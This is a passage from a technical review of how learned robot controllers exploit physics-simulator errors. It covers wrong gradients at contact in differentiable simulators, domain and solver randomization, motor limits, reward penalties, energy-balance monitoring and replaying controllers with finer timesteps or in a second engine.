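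Varying friction and mass also leaves many numerical errors unchanged, such as the square friction limit, and all the environments usually share one timestep and iteration limit. Newton lets some of its MuJoCo solver options differ between worlds, which could make a controller less dependent on a particular solver setting. However, its worlds must all contain the same shapes, so the collision geometry can't vary between worlds in the same run.

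Changing the engine after training is another way to add variation. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* describes training a controller for the four-legged ANYmal robot in Newton, checking it in PhysX and then running it on the real robot. Success in all three suggests that this controller doesn't rely on an error specific to Newton, but this is one example from the company that makes the software, and it doesn't show how many controllers would fail the check.

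None of this work measured how the number of environments, or the variation among them, affects exploitation. To test this directly, researchers could train controllers for the same total number of steps in 100 and in 10,000 environments, with and without variation. They could then rerun all the controllers with shorter time steps, more solver iterations and no contact limit, and compare how much reward each group lost.

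## Wrong gradients at contact in differentiable simulators

GPU simulators speed up training by running more episodes, while differentiable simulators get more information from each one. Along with the reward, a differentiable simulator returns the gradient, which lists how fast the reward changes as each of the controller's parameters changes. A learning algorithm can then adjust all the parameters at once in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Hu, Anderson and colleagues (2019) presented DiffTaichi, a programming language for such simulators, and trained a simulated robot to walk using 20 such adjustments.

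Contact can make a gradient zero, enormous or wrong in sign, even when the simulated motion is accurate. Developers often soften the contacts to get better gradients, but this can give a controller new errors to exploit.

### Three ways to compute a gradient

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is finite differences. This method runs the simulation twice with slightly different values of one parameter and divides the change in reward by the change in the parameter. It works with any simulator, but a controller with 10,000 parameters needs 10,001 runs for each gradient.

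Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every operation in the program. If *s_t* is the state after *t* steps and *A_t* is the matrix of derivatives of each new state with respect to the one before it, a small change at the start affects the final state by the product

ds_T/ds_0 = A_{T−1} … A_1 A_0

Software usually computes this product backwards, starting from the reward. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one simulation run, regardless of the number of parameters, but the program has to store the intermediate states or recompute them.

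Implicit differentiation skips the solver's iterations. It assumes that the solver found an exact solution to its equations, written *g*(*s*⁺, *θ*) = 0 for a parameter *θ*, and differentiates the equations:

ds⁺/dθ = −(∂g/∂s⁺)⁻¹ ∂g/∂θ

Automatic and implicit differentiation disagree when the solver stops early. Suppose a solver computes the force *mg* that holds up a block. It starts from zero, halves its error on every sweep and stops after three, so it returns 0.875*mg*. Automatic differentiation gives 0.875*g*, the correct derivative of the returned force with respect to mass, while implicit differentiation gives *g*, the correct derivative of the physical force.

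*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compared two ways of differentiating a solver that stops before it converges. The test used gradients to find the spring stiffnesses that would bring a simulated chain of masses and springs to a target position, which came from a fully converged simulation. With two solver sweeps per step, the exact derivative of the unconverged solver left a median of 0.4% of the initial error over 40 random problems, while implicit differentiation left 89%. At 16 sweeps, the two methods did about equally well. They also did about equally well from two sweeps onward when the target came from the same unconverged solver.

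The stiffnesses had to compensate for the solver's error to reach the converged target with only two sweeps, and only the gradient that included the error led to stiffnesses that did. A controller trained with the exact derivative of an unconverged solver could probably learn to exploit the solver's error in the same way, although the experiment had no controller and no contact.

### Two ways to improve a controller

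*Leveraging Reward Gradients For Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Physics Simulations* (2022) describes the direct use of gradients in Brax. The algorithm runs several episodes, averages the gradients of their total rewards and moves the parameters a small distance along the average:

θ⁺ = θ + α∇R

where *R* is the average total reward and *α* sets the size of the move.

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the gradient without differentiating the simulator. It adds random noise *w* to the controller's actions and observes which noise improved the reward. For a single action, the estimate is the average of

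w(R − b)/σ²

over many tries, where *σ* is the typical size of the noise and *b* is a baseline, such as the reward without noise. PPO, the algorithm that trained the flying humanoid, builds on this idea.

The sampling estimate of the gradient is noisy. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the bound on the estimate's variance grows with the numbers of steps and motors but doesn't depend on how steeply the simulator's output changes, which is why sampling can work better at contact.

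### No gradient before contact

In a billiards simulation by Hu and colleagues, the learner had to choose a shot that sent another ball to a target. At most starting angles the white ball hit nothing, and changing the angle slightly made no difference, so the gradient was zero and training made no progress. Their simulated robots had a similar problem after falling over, because small changes to the controller no longer moved them forward.

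Zero is the correct derivative in these cases, but it gives no direction for improvement. Sometimes no better method of differentiation could help, because the physical outcome doesn't depend on the input. Shu and colleagues give the example of a ball that comes to rest on a table in the same position whatever height it fell from.

Sampling does better here only if the noise is large enough for some shots to hit a ball, because it also gets no useful signal when every shot misses.

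### A bouncing ball with the wrong derivative

The time-of-impact error is more serious because the gradient points the wrong way. Hu and colleagues demonstrate it with a ball that moves down at constant speed, without gravity, hits a frictionless floor and bounces back at the same speed.

Suppose the ball moves at 1 m/s for 0.3 s. If it starts at height *q*, it travels down a distance *q* and then up for the remaining time, so it finishes at a height of 30 cm − *q*. Raising the start by 1 mm lowers the finish by 1 mm, so the correct derivative is −1.

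Now simulate this with 10 ms steps. The ball moves 1 cm per step, and the engine reverses its velocity once it is below the floor. If that takes *n* of the 30 steps, the final height in centimetres is

q − n + (30 − n) = q + 30 − 2n

Automatic differentiation treats *n* as a constant, because *n* is a whole number and a tiny change in *q* almost never changes it. It therefore returns a derivative of +1.

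| Starting height | Simulated final height | Exact final height |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 cm | 18.5 cm | 19.5 cm |
| 10.9 cm | 18.9 cm | 19.1 cm |
| 11.1 cm | 17.1 cm | 18.9 cm |
| 11.5 cm | 17.5 cm | 18.5 cm |

The simulated final height follows a sawtooth, rising along each tooth and then dropping by 2 cm when the ball takes one more time step to reach the floor. The slope averaged over many teeth is −1, the correct value, but the gradient gives only the slope of one tooth.

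A shorter timestep makes the teeth smaller without changing their slope. With 0.01 ms steps, the final height is accurate to 0.02 mm, but the derivative is still +1. A very small finite difference, the usual check on a gradient, also gives +1 and so appears to confirm the derivative. A finite difference of several centimetres would give about −1.

The repair is to calculate when the ball hits the floor within the step. If it starts the step at height *x* and falls at speed *v*, it hits after a time *x*/*v* and rises for the remainder, so it ends the step at

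v(h − x/v) = vh − x

The derivative with respect to *x* is now −1. Continuous collision detection uses the same calculation, but here its purpose is to correct the gradient.

Hu and colleagues trained controllers for mass-spring and rigid robots with and without the correction, repeating each experiment five times. The correction greatly improved training. It hardly changed the simulated motion, and a controller trained with it also worked in the simulator without it. These results are good evidence that the problem was the uncorrected gradient rather than the physics in the forward simulation. When such a gradient hinders training, the controller earns less reward than it could, so it isn't exploiting the simulator.

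### Why soft contacts need very small steps

MuJoCo's contacts behave like damped springs, so velocity changes gradually during an impact and the sawtooth argument doesn't apply directly. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) still reports large gradient errors. The paper simulates simple shapes thrown onto a surface in MJX at its default 2 ms step, and differentiates the final position with respect to the initial velocity. With stiff contacts, the final position oscillated rapidly as the initial velocity varied, and the gradient fluctuated widely.

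In a simpler test, a point bounced off either an ideal elastic floor or a spring-like one. Shorter time steps corrected the gradient only for the spring-like floor.

The undamped spring from the section on penetration shows how short timesteps may have to be for accurate derivatives. A 1 kg body lands at 1 m/s on a spring of 30,000 N/m and should leave at 1 m/s whatever height it started from. Its simulated exit speed, however, depends slightly on how deep it is when the engine first detects the contact. With a 1 ms step and no gravity, moving the start by 0.1 mm can change the height one second after the bounce by more than 2 mm, when the correct change is 0.1 mm. The height is off by only a few millimetres, but the derivative can be more than twenty times too large. The derivative's error shrinks in proportion to the timestep, so an accurate derivative would need steps of a few microseconds.

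Paulus and colleagues built DiffMJX, a version of MJX that takes tiny steps mainly during impacts instead of throughout the simulation. It computes each step with two integration rules of different accuracy and shortens the step when the results disagree. The researchers also smoothed parts of the collision code that switched abruptly between cases. In a test with a bouncing cube, adaptive steps reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computation.

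### Jumps that the gradient misses

Even with correct impact times, the gradient isn't useful where a tiny change in the input leads to a different collision, because the outcome jumps. For example, a tilted box may land on its left corner instead of its right, or a ball may hit a wall instead of clearing it.

Suppose a throw earns 1 point if it clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. The controller's throwing speed varies randomly around the minimum needed to clear the wall, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Raising the average speed increases the chance of success by about 0.4 per m/s, which is the gradient that training needs. But a tiny change in speed doesn't change whether an individual throw clears the wall, so every simulator gradient is zero, and so is their average, even over a million throws. The sampling estimate does average to the correct value of about 0.4.

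Smoothing the jump slightly may not help. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.001 m/s, its slope there is 1,000. In a batch of 100 throws, there is a 96% chance that none falls in that range, which makes the estimated gradient zero. If one does, the estimate is 10, which is 25 times the true value. The sampling estimate from the same 100 throws is typically between 0.34 and 0.46.

Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is hard to notice because most batches contain only zeros, so the estimates look consistent. They describe the same problem in simulated friction, where making the transition between sticking and sliding more realistic also makes it steeper.

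They compared the two kinds of gradient on several small tasks:

- In a task where a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible, simulator gradients kept improving the hit until the ball missed the bar altogether. Sampling settled on a safer hit.
- In a tennis task, a controller with 21 parameters moved a paddle to bounce balls towards a target over 200 steps. Although the simulator used the time-of-impact correction, the controller trained with its gradients missed many of the balls. Sampling found a controller that returned them from a range of starting positions.
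- In a pushing task, one block had to push another to a goal within 200 steps. Simulator gradients did better with a soft contact spring of stiffness 10, and sampling did better with a stiffness of 1,000.

The pushing task had no jump, but stiff springs make the contact force change steeply with position, so the gradient varies greatly between samples and its average becomes unreliable.

Suh and colleagues also combined the two estimates, giving the simulator gradient a weight between 0 and 1. Choosing the weight by variance alone would fail in the wall example, because a batch of zeros has no variance. Their method therefore also limits the weight when the two estimates disagree. In the pushing task it matched whichever estimate worked better, and in the tennis task it learned slightly faster than sampling alone.

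These tasks isolate particular difficulties, so they don't show how common each one is in robot training. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) question whether jumps are the main obstacle. They got strong results on robot control tasks by weighting the two estimates at each step according to their variance, without trying to detect jumps. So for standard robot tasks, controlling variance may matter more than finding every jump.

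### Gradients that grow over long runs

Automatic differentiation multiplies matrices across simulation steps, and their product can grow or shrink exponentially. Over 1,000 steps, a small difference that grows by 2% per step becomes about 400 million times larger, while one that shrinks by 1% per step falls to 0.004% of its original size.

Such growth can correctly describe the motion. In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum, a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different outcome. The derivative of one run is then huge, while the average reward over many slightly different runs may change smoothly. In Suh and colleagues' pendulum test, the simulator gradient became more variable than the sampling estimate as the run got longer. Shu and colleagues credit *Gradients Are Not All You Need*, a 2021 paper by Metz and colleagues, with the clearest statement of this problem. The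 paper documents the problem in several fields.

Repeated contact can have a similar effect. Shu and colleagues launched a chain of masses at a wall many times, with starting velocities that differed by about one part in a million. The spread in the gradients grew about seventyfold between step 40 and step 1,300 when a second wall made the chain bounce back and forth, but didn't grow with only one wall. They caution that this doesn't prove the motion was chaotic.

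They also found that single precision, which most GPU simulators use, can make a gradient wrong before the gradient looks unusual. In a test with the same kind of chain and no walls, single and double precision gave nearly the same gradient for the first 40 steps. By 320 steps the two gradients pointed about 60 degrees apart, although the quantity being optimized differed by at most about 0.02%. The rounding errors came from the simulated motion, so computing only the derivatives in double precision didn't help.

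A common remedy is to differentiate over a shorter period. Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits each run into short windows. It differentiates the simulator within each window and uses a second neural network, called a critic, to estimate the reward after it. If differences grow by 2% per step, they grow by a factor of only 1.8 in 30 steps. But the gradient now depends on the critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

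A later method, AHAC, adjusts the window's length, ending it early at stiff contacts. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) argues that this discards information about how an action affects the motion after the contact, which a robot may need to learn contact-heavy tasks. Its approach keeps those contacts in the gradient and smooths them.

### When the simulated contact is softened

The easiest way to get smoother gradients is to make contact smoother, either by replacing a hard floor with a weak spring or by starting the contact force before the bodies touch. This can work well. Shu and colleagues report that Schwarke and colleagues trained a walking controller in a smoothed simulator and ran it on a real robot.

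But the controller now earns its reward in a simulation with softened contact. In a simulation by Paulus and colleagues, contact forces acted at a distance and made a four-legged robot hover above the ground. No learning was involved, but a controller rewarded for moving without dragging its feet could learn to glide this way. This would be an exploit, because the controller would lose the reward when its feet had to touch the floor. With a weak contact spring, a controller could instead push a peg into the side of its socket, as in the insertion task in the previous section.

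*Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke et al., 2024) compares several contact models on a falling sphere. Hard contact produced jumps in position and velocity. Adding noise smoothed the average outcome but left the simulator gradient biased and uninformative. The spring model gave smoother results, but its behaviour depended on the timestep and the objects' masses, so users have to retune it for each simulation. Every setting trades accuracy against stability and smoothness.

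Suh and colleagues suggest starting with smooth contact and making it more realistic as training proceeds. A controller that had learned to rely on forces at a distance would then lose reward in the later stages, so further training would tend to change its behavior. This should reduce exploitation of the smooth contact if training continues long enough with realistic contact.

### Smoothing only the gradient

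Other methods keep the simulated motion realistic and soften the contact only when computing the gradient. Paulus and colleagues call their version contacts from distance. Let *F* be the normal rate of change of the robot's state and *F̃* the rate with extra forces that begin before contact. The program computes

F + F̃ − F̃

but treats *F* and the last term as constants when it differentiates. The value is *F*, so the robot moves normally and doesn't hover. The derivative is that of *F̃*, so it isn't zero when a hand is near a ball without touching it. The simulator has to compute the forces twice, but it differentiates only once.

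They tested this on a planning task with a simulated racket and a muscle-driven arm. A ball began on a path that missed both. The planner had to hit it with the racket, catch it with the other hand and bring it to a target, while minimizing only the ball's distance from the target. At each stage it improved a 256-step plan with 32 gradient updates, carried out 16 steps and planned again. It solved the task only with contacts from distance. Another planner, which chose the best of up to 1,024 random plans, nearly solved the task but had trouble holding the ball steady.

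In another task, a hand with 39 muscles had to swap two balls. The sampling planner struggled, but gradient-based optimization solved the task reliably with or without the extra forces, because gravity already kept the balls in contact with the hand.

A test on real data also supports the method. Paulus and colleagues used the simulator to estimate the size of a 10 cm cube from recordings of it being tossed onto a table. With ordinary MJX gradients, the estimation often stalled when the first guess was 6 or 14 cm. Contacts from distance fixed this and brought the estimates within about 5% of the true size. Adaptive steps made them even more accurate.

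Dojo gets its smoother gradient from inside the contact solver. An ideal contact requires the gap times the force to be zero. Solvers of Dojo's type replace zero with a small number *κ* and reduce it as they go:

gap × force = κ

Suppose a foot carries 100 N. With *κ* = 0.1 N·m, it rests 1 mm above the floor, and the force changes with height like a spring of 100,000 N/m. With *κ* = 0.0001 N·m, the gap is a thousandth of a millimetre and the contact is a thousand times stiffer. Dojo can use the small value for the motion and take the gradient from an earlier stage of the solution, when *κ* was larger. Shu and colleagues recommend reporting both values of *κ*. If the final *κ* is too large, the contact force will hold the robot above the floor in the simulated motion as well as in the gradient calculation.

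A third approach uses one model for simulation and another for the gradient. Song and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym, which doesn't supply gradients, and took the gradient from a simpler model that treats the robot as a single rigid body. Their controller worked on a real robot. *DiffContact* (2026) points out that the simpler model needs a gait schedule fixed in advance. DiffContact instead simulates the whole jointed robot with hard contact and relaxes the friction and contact equations only when computing the gradient.

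All these methods calculate the reward from the realistic simulation, so a controller can't collect reward from the artificial forces. But it can still exploit errors in that simulation, such as those caused by a faulty collision test or too few solver iterations, because a smoother gradient doesn't fix them.

The altered gradient may also mislead training. It is no longer the derivative of the reward, and Shu and colleagues note that it may not be the derivative of any single quantity. So the usual guarantees that small steps improve the result don't apply without further conditions. Paulus and colleagues' planner kept the best plan it found in each round because the cost sometimes rose between updates.

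### Whether gradients increase exploitation

No experiment seems to have tested whether gradient-based training exploits simulator errors more or less than sampling does. Suh and colleagues compared how well the two methods optimized a task, and Paulus and colleagues compared the objective values their planners reached. Neither team corrected a simulator error and measured how much worse each method then did. Paulus and colleagues also ran their gradient planner in the same simulator it used for planning, so its low objective value can't show whether a catch depended on a contact error.

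How much a simulator's gradient helps a controller exploit an error probably depends on the error. The gradient should lead training quickly to errors that change smoothly. With a 10 ms step, the 30,000 N/m spring pushes a body out faster the deeper the overlap is when the engine first detects it. Between 5 and 10 mm, each extra millimetre adds 0.3 m/s to the exit speed. Automatic differentiation returns exactly that slope, so a controller rewarded for jumping would learn to time its landings for a deeper overlap. Sampling could find the same strategy, but it would need many noisy landings to detect the trend.

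Sampling is more likely than gradient-based training to find a rare collision bug. There was no sign that the can would shoot out of the basket until the engine reported a false contact, so a gradient computed just before then would be unlikely to point towards the bug. Random exploration can trigger the bug by accident, and gradient-based training has fewer chances to do so because it tends to use far fewer simulation steps.

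Wrong gradients might prevent some exploits by steering training away from them, but this protection is unreliable. The time-of-impact error reverses the gradient for good bounces as well as bad ones, and a team that corrects the error to improve training would lose any protection it provided.

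## Preventing and detecting exploitation

A team can prevent or detect exploitation by varying the simulated world, tightening the simulator's settings, limiting what the controller can do, or checking its behaviour after training. Each approach works against only some of the simulator's errors.

### Randomizing the robot and its surroundings

Domain randomization is the most familiar remedy. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, used it to train controllers in Bullet for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They drew new physical parameters at the start of every episode, including these:

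| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass | 80 to 120% of the measured value |
| Inertia | 50 to 150% of the estimate |
| Motor strength | 80 to 120% |
| Time between commands | 3 to 20 ms |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms |
| Friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.25 |

During training they also pushed the simulated robot with a force of 130 to 220 N every 1.2 seconds. For each comparison they trained 100 controllers, chose the three with the highest simulated rewards and ran each three times on the real robot.

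Randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real rewards. Controllers trained with randomization and a small set of observations trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. Randomization also made the controllers move more cautiously, which lowered their average reward in simulation.

Random pushes couldn't make up for a poor simulator. Controllers trained with these pushes in the basic version of Bullet scored well in simulation but badly on the robot. Good transfer required a realistic motor model and delay. Bullet's built-in position motor meets its target at the end of each step, so it stays stable at settings that would make a real motor oscillate.

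Two other studies support randomization. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng and colleagues trained an arm to push a puck to a target. Their best controller succeeded in about nine out of ten real trials, while one trained without randomization never succeeded. Holding the time between actions constant during training hurt performance more than holding the arm's mass constant. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) widened the randomization ranges automatically whenever the controller performed well. The real hand solved 60% of easier scrambles and 20% of the hardest ones.

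Randomized training in simulation is still common, but it no longer dominates research on robot hands. Abuelsamen reports that 22 of 34 papers from 2025, and 8 of 13 from part of 2026, train on human demonstrations instead. A controller that only imitates people has less opportunity to find simulator errors, because no algorithm searches the simulator for reward.

### Errors that survive in every sampled world

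In all three randomization studies, every sampled world ran on the same engine. Tan and colleagues varied the friction coefficient but left Bullet's other contact parameters at their defaults. If the solver creates energy in every sampled world, randomization does not discourage the behaviour that triggers it.

The velocity correction for overlapping bodies is a simple example. It pushes them apart at a speed that depends on the overlap depth, the timestep and the correction fraction *β*, but not on mass, friction or motor strength. With *β* = 0.2 and a 2 ms timestep, a 5 mm overlap produces a separation speed of 0.5 m/s in every world in the table.

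The energy gained at the knee from the section on joint limits depends on the randomized parameters, but randomizing them does not remove the exploit. The motor pressed that knee 5.7 degrees past its limit, more than the 2.3 degrees at which the correction starts to return surplus energy. Over Tan and colleagues' ranges for inertia and motor strength, this threshold varies from 1.2 to 5.5 degrees, so it stays below 5.7. A controller that can reach 5.7 degrees therefore gains between 0.05 and 2.95 J everywhere in those ranges.

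Randomization works better against exploits that need precise timing. In an earlier example, a foot landing at 1 m/s gained energy if the engine first detected it 10 mm inside the floor, and lost energy at 5 mm. The foot travels that extra 5 mm in 5 ms. A controller can't time a landing that precisely if its commands arrive after an unknown delay of 0 to 40 ms. But if the delay stays the same for a whole episode, a controller with memory may be able to work it out and adjust.

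### Randomizing the solver

A more direct defence is to vary the settings that produce the error, such as the timestep, the number of solver iterations and the contact stiffness. This helps only if the exploit fails at some of the values used.

Suppose each world's *β* is drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.8, the range that ODE's manual recommends. By the formula in the section on penetration, a loose body 5 mm inside the floor coasts out whenever *β* is above about 0.125. The same exploit therefore still works in about 96% of the worlds, although the exit speed varies.

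Now suppose a trick costs a walker 1 point of reward in lost time and returns 3 points wherever the error is present. If the error is present in a fraction *p* of worlds, the average gain is

3p − 1

Training should discourage the trick only if *p* is below one third, so more than two thirds of the worlds need accurate settings. If an accurate world takes four times as much physics computation as a fast one, the whole run takes about three times as much as it would with fast settings throughout. Training with fast settings and switching to accurate ones for the last tenth of the steps would add only 30%, but the controller may not unlearn the trick in that time.

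The frame skip has to change with the timestep so that the controller still acts at the same rate. Environments on a GPU usually share a timestep, so each timestep may need its own batch.

Researchers don't seem to have tested solver randomization against a known exploit. Tan and colleagues varied the time between commands, which may differ from the physics timestep. They also mention training across several simulators, which Boeing and Bräunl explored in *Leveraging Multiple Simulators for Crossing the Reality Gap* (2012). Training this way should work best when the engines make different errors.

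### Stricter settings

Stricter simulator settings reduce the error. Abuelsamen points out that overlap between bodies has three sources in a typical engine: movement during a time step, the chosen softness of the contact, and a solver that stops early. A different setting controls each source, and he found no measurement of which one matters most in a grasp.

| Change | Errors it reduces | Cost | What can remain or get worse |
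|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter timestep | Missed collisions, deep landings, integration error | Half the step needs about twice the physics computation | False contacts, square friction limits |
| More iterations | Stretched joints, sinking loads, wrong friction limits | More solver time | Stronger response to false contacts |
| Lower cap on depenetration speed | Energy gained from overlaps | Little computation | Bodies stay overlapped for longer |
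| Round friction cone | Wrong grip between the friction axes | Sometimes a slower or less robust solver | Creep |
| Stiffer friction or a no-slip pass | Creep | Possible instability | Wrong grip between the friction axes |

Stricter settings can make errors worse. In Zhou and colleagues' basket test, more iterations nearly doubled the can's exit speed. If *β* stays fixed, cutting the timestep from 2 ms to 0.5 ms raises the correction speed for a 5 mm overlap from 0.5 to 2 m/s. Ordinary landings don't get worse, because the bodies overlap less at the shorter timestep, but false contacts and badly prepared scenes do. Capping the depenetration speed is sensible with either change.

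Some newer methods provide part of the benefit of shorter timesteps with less computation. MuJoCo's discrete integrator keeps stiff servos stable at long timesteps, though it adds damping. Substeps reduce solver error without necessarily checking for collisions more often.

Replacing the contact model is a more drastic option. He et al. found that their learned collision model also cut the time for a collision-heavy search by 42 to 48% compared with MuJoCo. But each network covers only one pair of shapes, so a scene with ten different shapes that can all collide with one another would need 45 networks.

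### Limits on the motors

A controller can't trigger a simulator error that requires more torque than its motors can produce. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, found that a simulated two-legged walker sometimes learned to hop, possibly because its ankles were too strong. After they cut the ankle torque limit from 100 to 20, training reliably produced gaits closer to human running. However, the hopping may have been physically correct for a walker with unrealistically strong ankles, so the lower limit didn't necessarily prevent an exploit.

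Weak motors also make learning harder. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) multiplied the default torque limits by 0.6 to 1.6. Controllers with higher limits earned more reward, while those with low limits were more likely to get stuck or fail to walk at all. They suggest starting with high limits and lowering them during training. This should also remove exploits that need the extra torque, provided training continues long enough at the lower limit.

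A torque limit alone leaves power unlimited, as it does in HalfCheetah. Tan and colleagues' motor model avoids this. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the available torque falls as speed rises:

τ = K(V − Kω)/R

Here *V* is the supply voltage, *R* the resistance, *K* the motor constant and *ω* the speed. With 16 V, 0.2 ohms and *K* = 0.1, the motor produces 8 N·m of torque at rest and none at 160 rad/s. Its mechanical power peaks at 320 W. If the only limit were a fixed 8 N·m of torque, the motor could deliver 1,280 W at 160 rad/s, and more at higher speeds. The formula overestimates torque at high currents, so Tan and colleagues added a correction.

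Unlike a cap on limb speed, a motor model can't change the robot's total momentum, because it changes the torque on both sides of a joint equally.

### Penalties that hide the error

Another approach is to subtract reward for suspicious behaviour. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DeVI*, trained simulated people in Isaac Gym to handle objects by imitating generated videos. To limit the penetration that remains when the solver runs out of iterations, they multiply the reward by

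r = exp(−0.00002 P)

where *P* is the power at the joints, torque times joint speed added over all of them. If *P* is in watts, 100 W lowers the reward by 0.2% and 5,000 W lowers it by about 10%. The penalty therefore discourages violent movements but hardly affects gentle ones. A finger pressing steadily into an object isn't moving, so it uses no mechanical power and incurs no penalty, however deep it is.

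Kim and colleagues measured penetration with the penalty in place. It averaged 2.4 mm over 15 motions and 7.1 mm in the worst one, a hand holding a camera. The smallest value, 0.5 mm, came from the only motion that failed, in which the hand couldn't get its fingers under a book. Kim and colleagues don't report a run without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown. Some of the measured overlap may also come from differences between the visible shapes and the simpler ones used for collisions.

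An energy penalty can even strengthen the incentive to exploit a simulator error. Tan and colleagues subtract a term for motor energy from the reward for forward movement. This encouraged efficiency, and on the real robot the learned gallop used 189 W, compared with 290 W for a hand-designed gallop of about the same speed. But the penalty counts only energy that passes through the motors. If a simulated robot needs 50 W to run and gets 30 W from a faulty floor, the penalty applies to only 20 W, so the controller gets a higher reward by taking energy from the floor.

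Penalties on contact force and joint limits have similar gaps. PyBullet's walking tasks penalize a controller for approaching its joint limits, according to Reda and colleagues. This keeps the joints away from a faulty limit most of the time, but the limit still returns too much energy when they reach it. Training still favors an exploit whenever the extra reward is larger than the penalty. If a contact-force penalty applies only above 500 N, the controller can learn to exploit a contact at 490 N.

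Penalizing a quantity during training makes it less useful for finding exploits, because the controller learns to keep it low. Teams should therefore keep at least one physical check, such as the energy balance, out of the reward.

### Ending the episode early

Early termination stops a controller from earning reward after a forbidden event. Tan and colleagues ended an episode when the robot tilted more than 0.5 radians. Abuelsamen describes DyDexHandover, a method for passing objects between two robot hands that resets the episode after an unintended arm collision.

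These rules catch only errors in the quantities they measure. Kim and colleagues end an episode when the fingertips are on average more than 40 mm from their intended positions, but a fingertip can sink several millimetres into an object without coming near that limit. Abuelsamen also describes BimanGrasp, which rejects a two-handed grasp if total penetration exceeds 1.5 mm. BimanGrasp applies this limit to computed grasps, but a training program could end an episode on the same condition.

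The effect also depends on the sign of the reward. A walker that earns a point for every step it stays upright loses many points if the episode ends early. But a controller that loses a point per step until it finishes a task gains by ending the episode early, so it may learn to trigger the error. A termination penalty prevents this if it exceeds what the controller would have lost by continuing.

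### Checking the energy at every step

The most direct way to find free energy is to keep accounts during the simulation. At each step, a monitoring program can do the following:

1. Record the total energy *E* before and *E*⁺ after the step, including kinetic energy, gravitational energy and energy stored in springs.
2. Calculate the work *W* done by the motors and any outside push, as *hτ*ᵀ(*v* + *v*⁺)/2, where *v* and *v*⁺ are the velocities before and after the step.
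3. Calculate the surplus, *E*⁺ − *E* − *W*. If the floor doesn't move, this should be zero or negative.
4. For each contact and joint limit, calculate the work done by its impulse, *λ*ᵀ(*u* + *u*⁺)/2, where *u* and *u*⁺ are the relative velocities there. Add this to a running total that starts when the contact begins. The total should never rise above zero.

The fourth calculation keeps a running total of the energy exchanged at each contact, which shows errors that the overall balance can miss. If one foot gains 2 J from the floor while friction at the other removes 3 J, the robot as a whole loses 1 J and appears normal, but the first foot's total shows the gain. Because the total is cumulative, a soft contact can return energy it stored earlier without being counted as an error.

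The table applies these steps to a 1 kg body with *β* = 0.2 and a 2 ms timestep. In one case the body has just landed, and in the other it starts at rest inside the floor.

| | Landing at 1 m/s, 1 mm deep | At rest, 5 mm deep |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity after the step | 0.1 m/s upwards | 0.5 m/s upwards |
| Contact impulse | 1.12 N·s | 0.52 N·s |
| Average velocity | −0.45 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Work by the contact | −0.50 J | 0.13 J |
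| Work by motors | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus | −0.49 J | 0.13 J |

The landing passes because the floor removed energy. The second case fails both checks at the first step, before the body has visibly moved.

A small tolerance is necessary because the integrator also introduces errors. In free flight, semi-implicit Euler loses *mg*²*h*²/2 of energy per step. For a 10 kg robot with a 2 ms step, the loss is about 1 J per second, which could hide an energy surplus of the same size. Dropping the robot with its motors off measures this error.

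The calculations take little time compared with solving the contacts, provided the engine reports the forces it actually applied. An energy check still misses several errors, which need checks of their own:

- For momentum, compare the change in the robot's total momentum with the impulse from gravity and all outside forces.
- For friction, divide the tangential force by *μ* times the normal force. The result should never exceed 1, but a square friction limit can give 1.41 on the diagonal.
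- For false contacts, compare the reported depth with a separate distance calculation.
- For missed collisions, check whether a limb's path between two steps crossed a wall.

### Repeating the run with a finer timestep

A surplus shows that an error occurred, but the controller may not rely on the error. Rerunning the behaviour with the error reduced shows how much of the reward depends on it.

One way to detect exploitation is to save the state shortly before a suspicious event and replay the same motor commands with a shorter timestep and a proportionally larger frame skip. The replay should cover only a fraction of a second, because contact amplifies small differences. A second replay, with the original timestep and the starting position shifted by a micrometre, shows how much of the difference comes from ordinary sensitivity to small changes.

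For a whole episode, it is better to let the controller react to the new motion and to average the reward over many starting states. Suppose the average reward is 100 at 4 ms, 70 at 2 ms and 55 at 1 ms. Each halving of the step halves the loss, so the reward is heading towards

55 − (70 − 55) = 40

About 60 of the original 100 points then depend on the timestep. This could be due to exploitation, or the controller may just have adapted to the motion at 4 ms. The case for exploitation would be much stronger if an energy surplus shrank along with the reward.

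Other settings, such as ERP and CFM in ODE, may need to change with the timestep. Replaying with a different timestep will not reveal MuJoCo's friction creep or a square friction limit, so the replay should also include a run with a different contact setting or friction cone.

### Running the controller in a second engine

Testing a controller in a different physics engine can reveal errors that remain at every timestep size. Teams that train controllers for legged robots in Isaac Gym or Isaac Lab now often test them in MuJoCo before using hardware. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024), a training package for humanoid robots, includes this step.

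Passing a test in a second simulator is useful evidence, but a failure is much harder to interpret because the two engines can diverge even when no controller is exploiting either one. Yu and colleagues trained controllers in DART and tested them in MuJoCo. When they gave a one-legged hopper the same starting state and the same random motor commands in both engines, it soon reached notably different positions and speeds.

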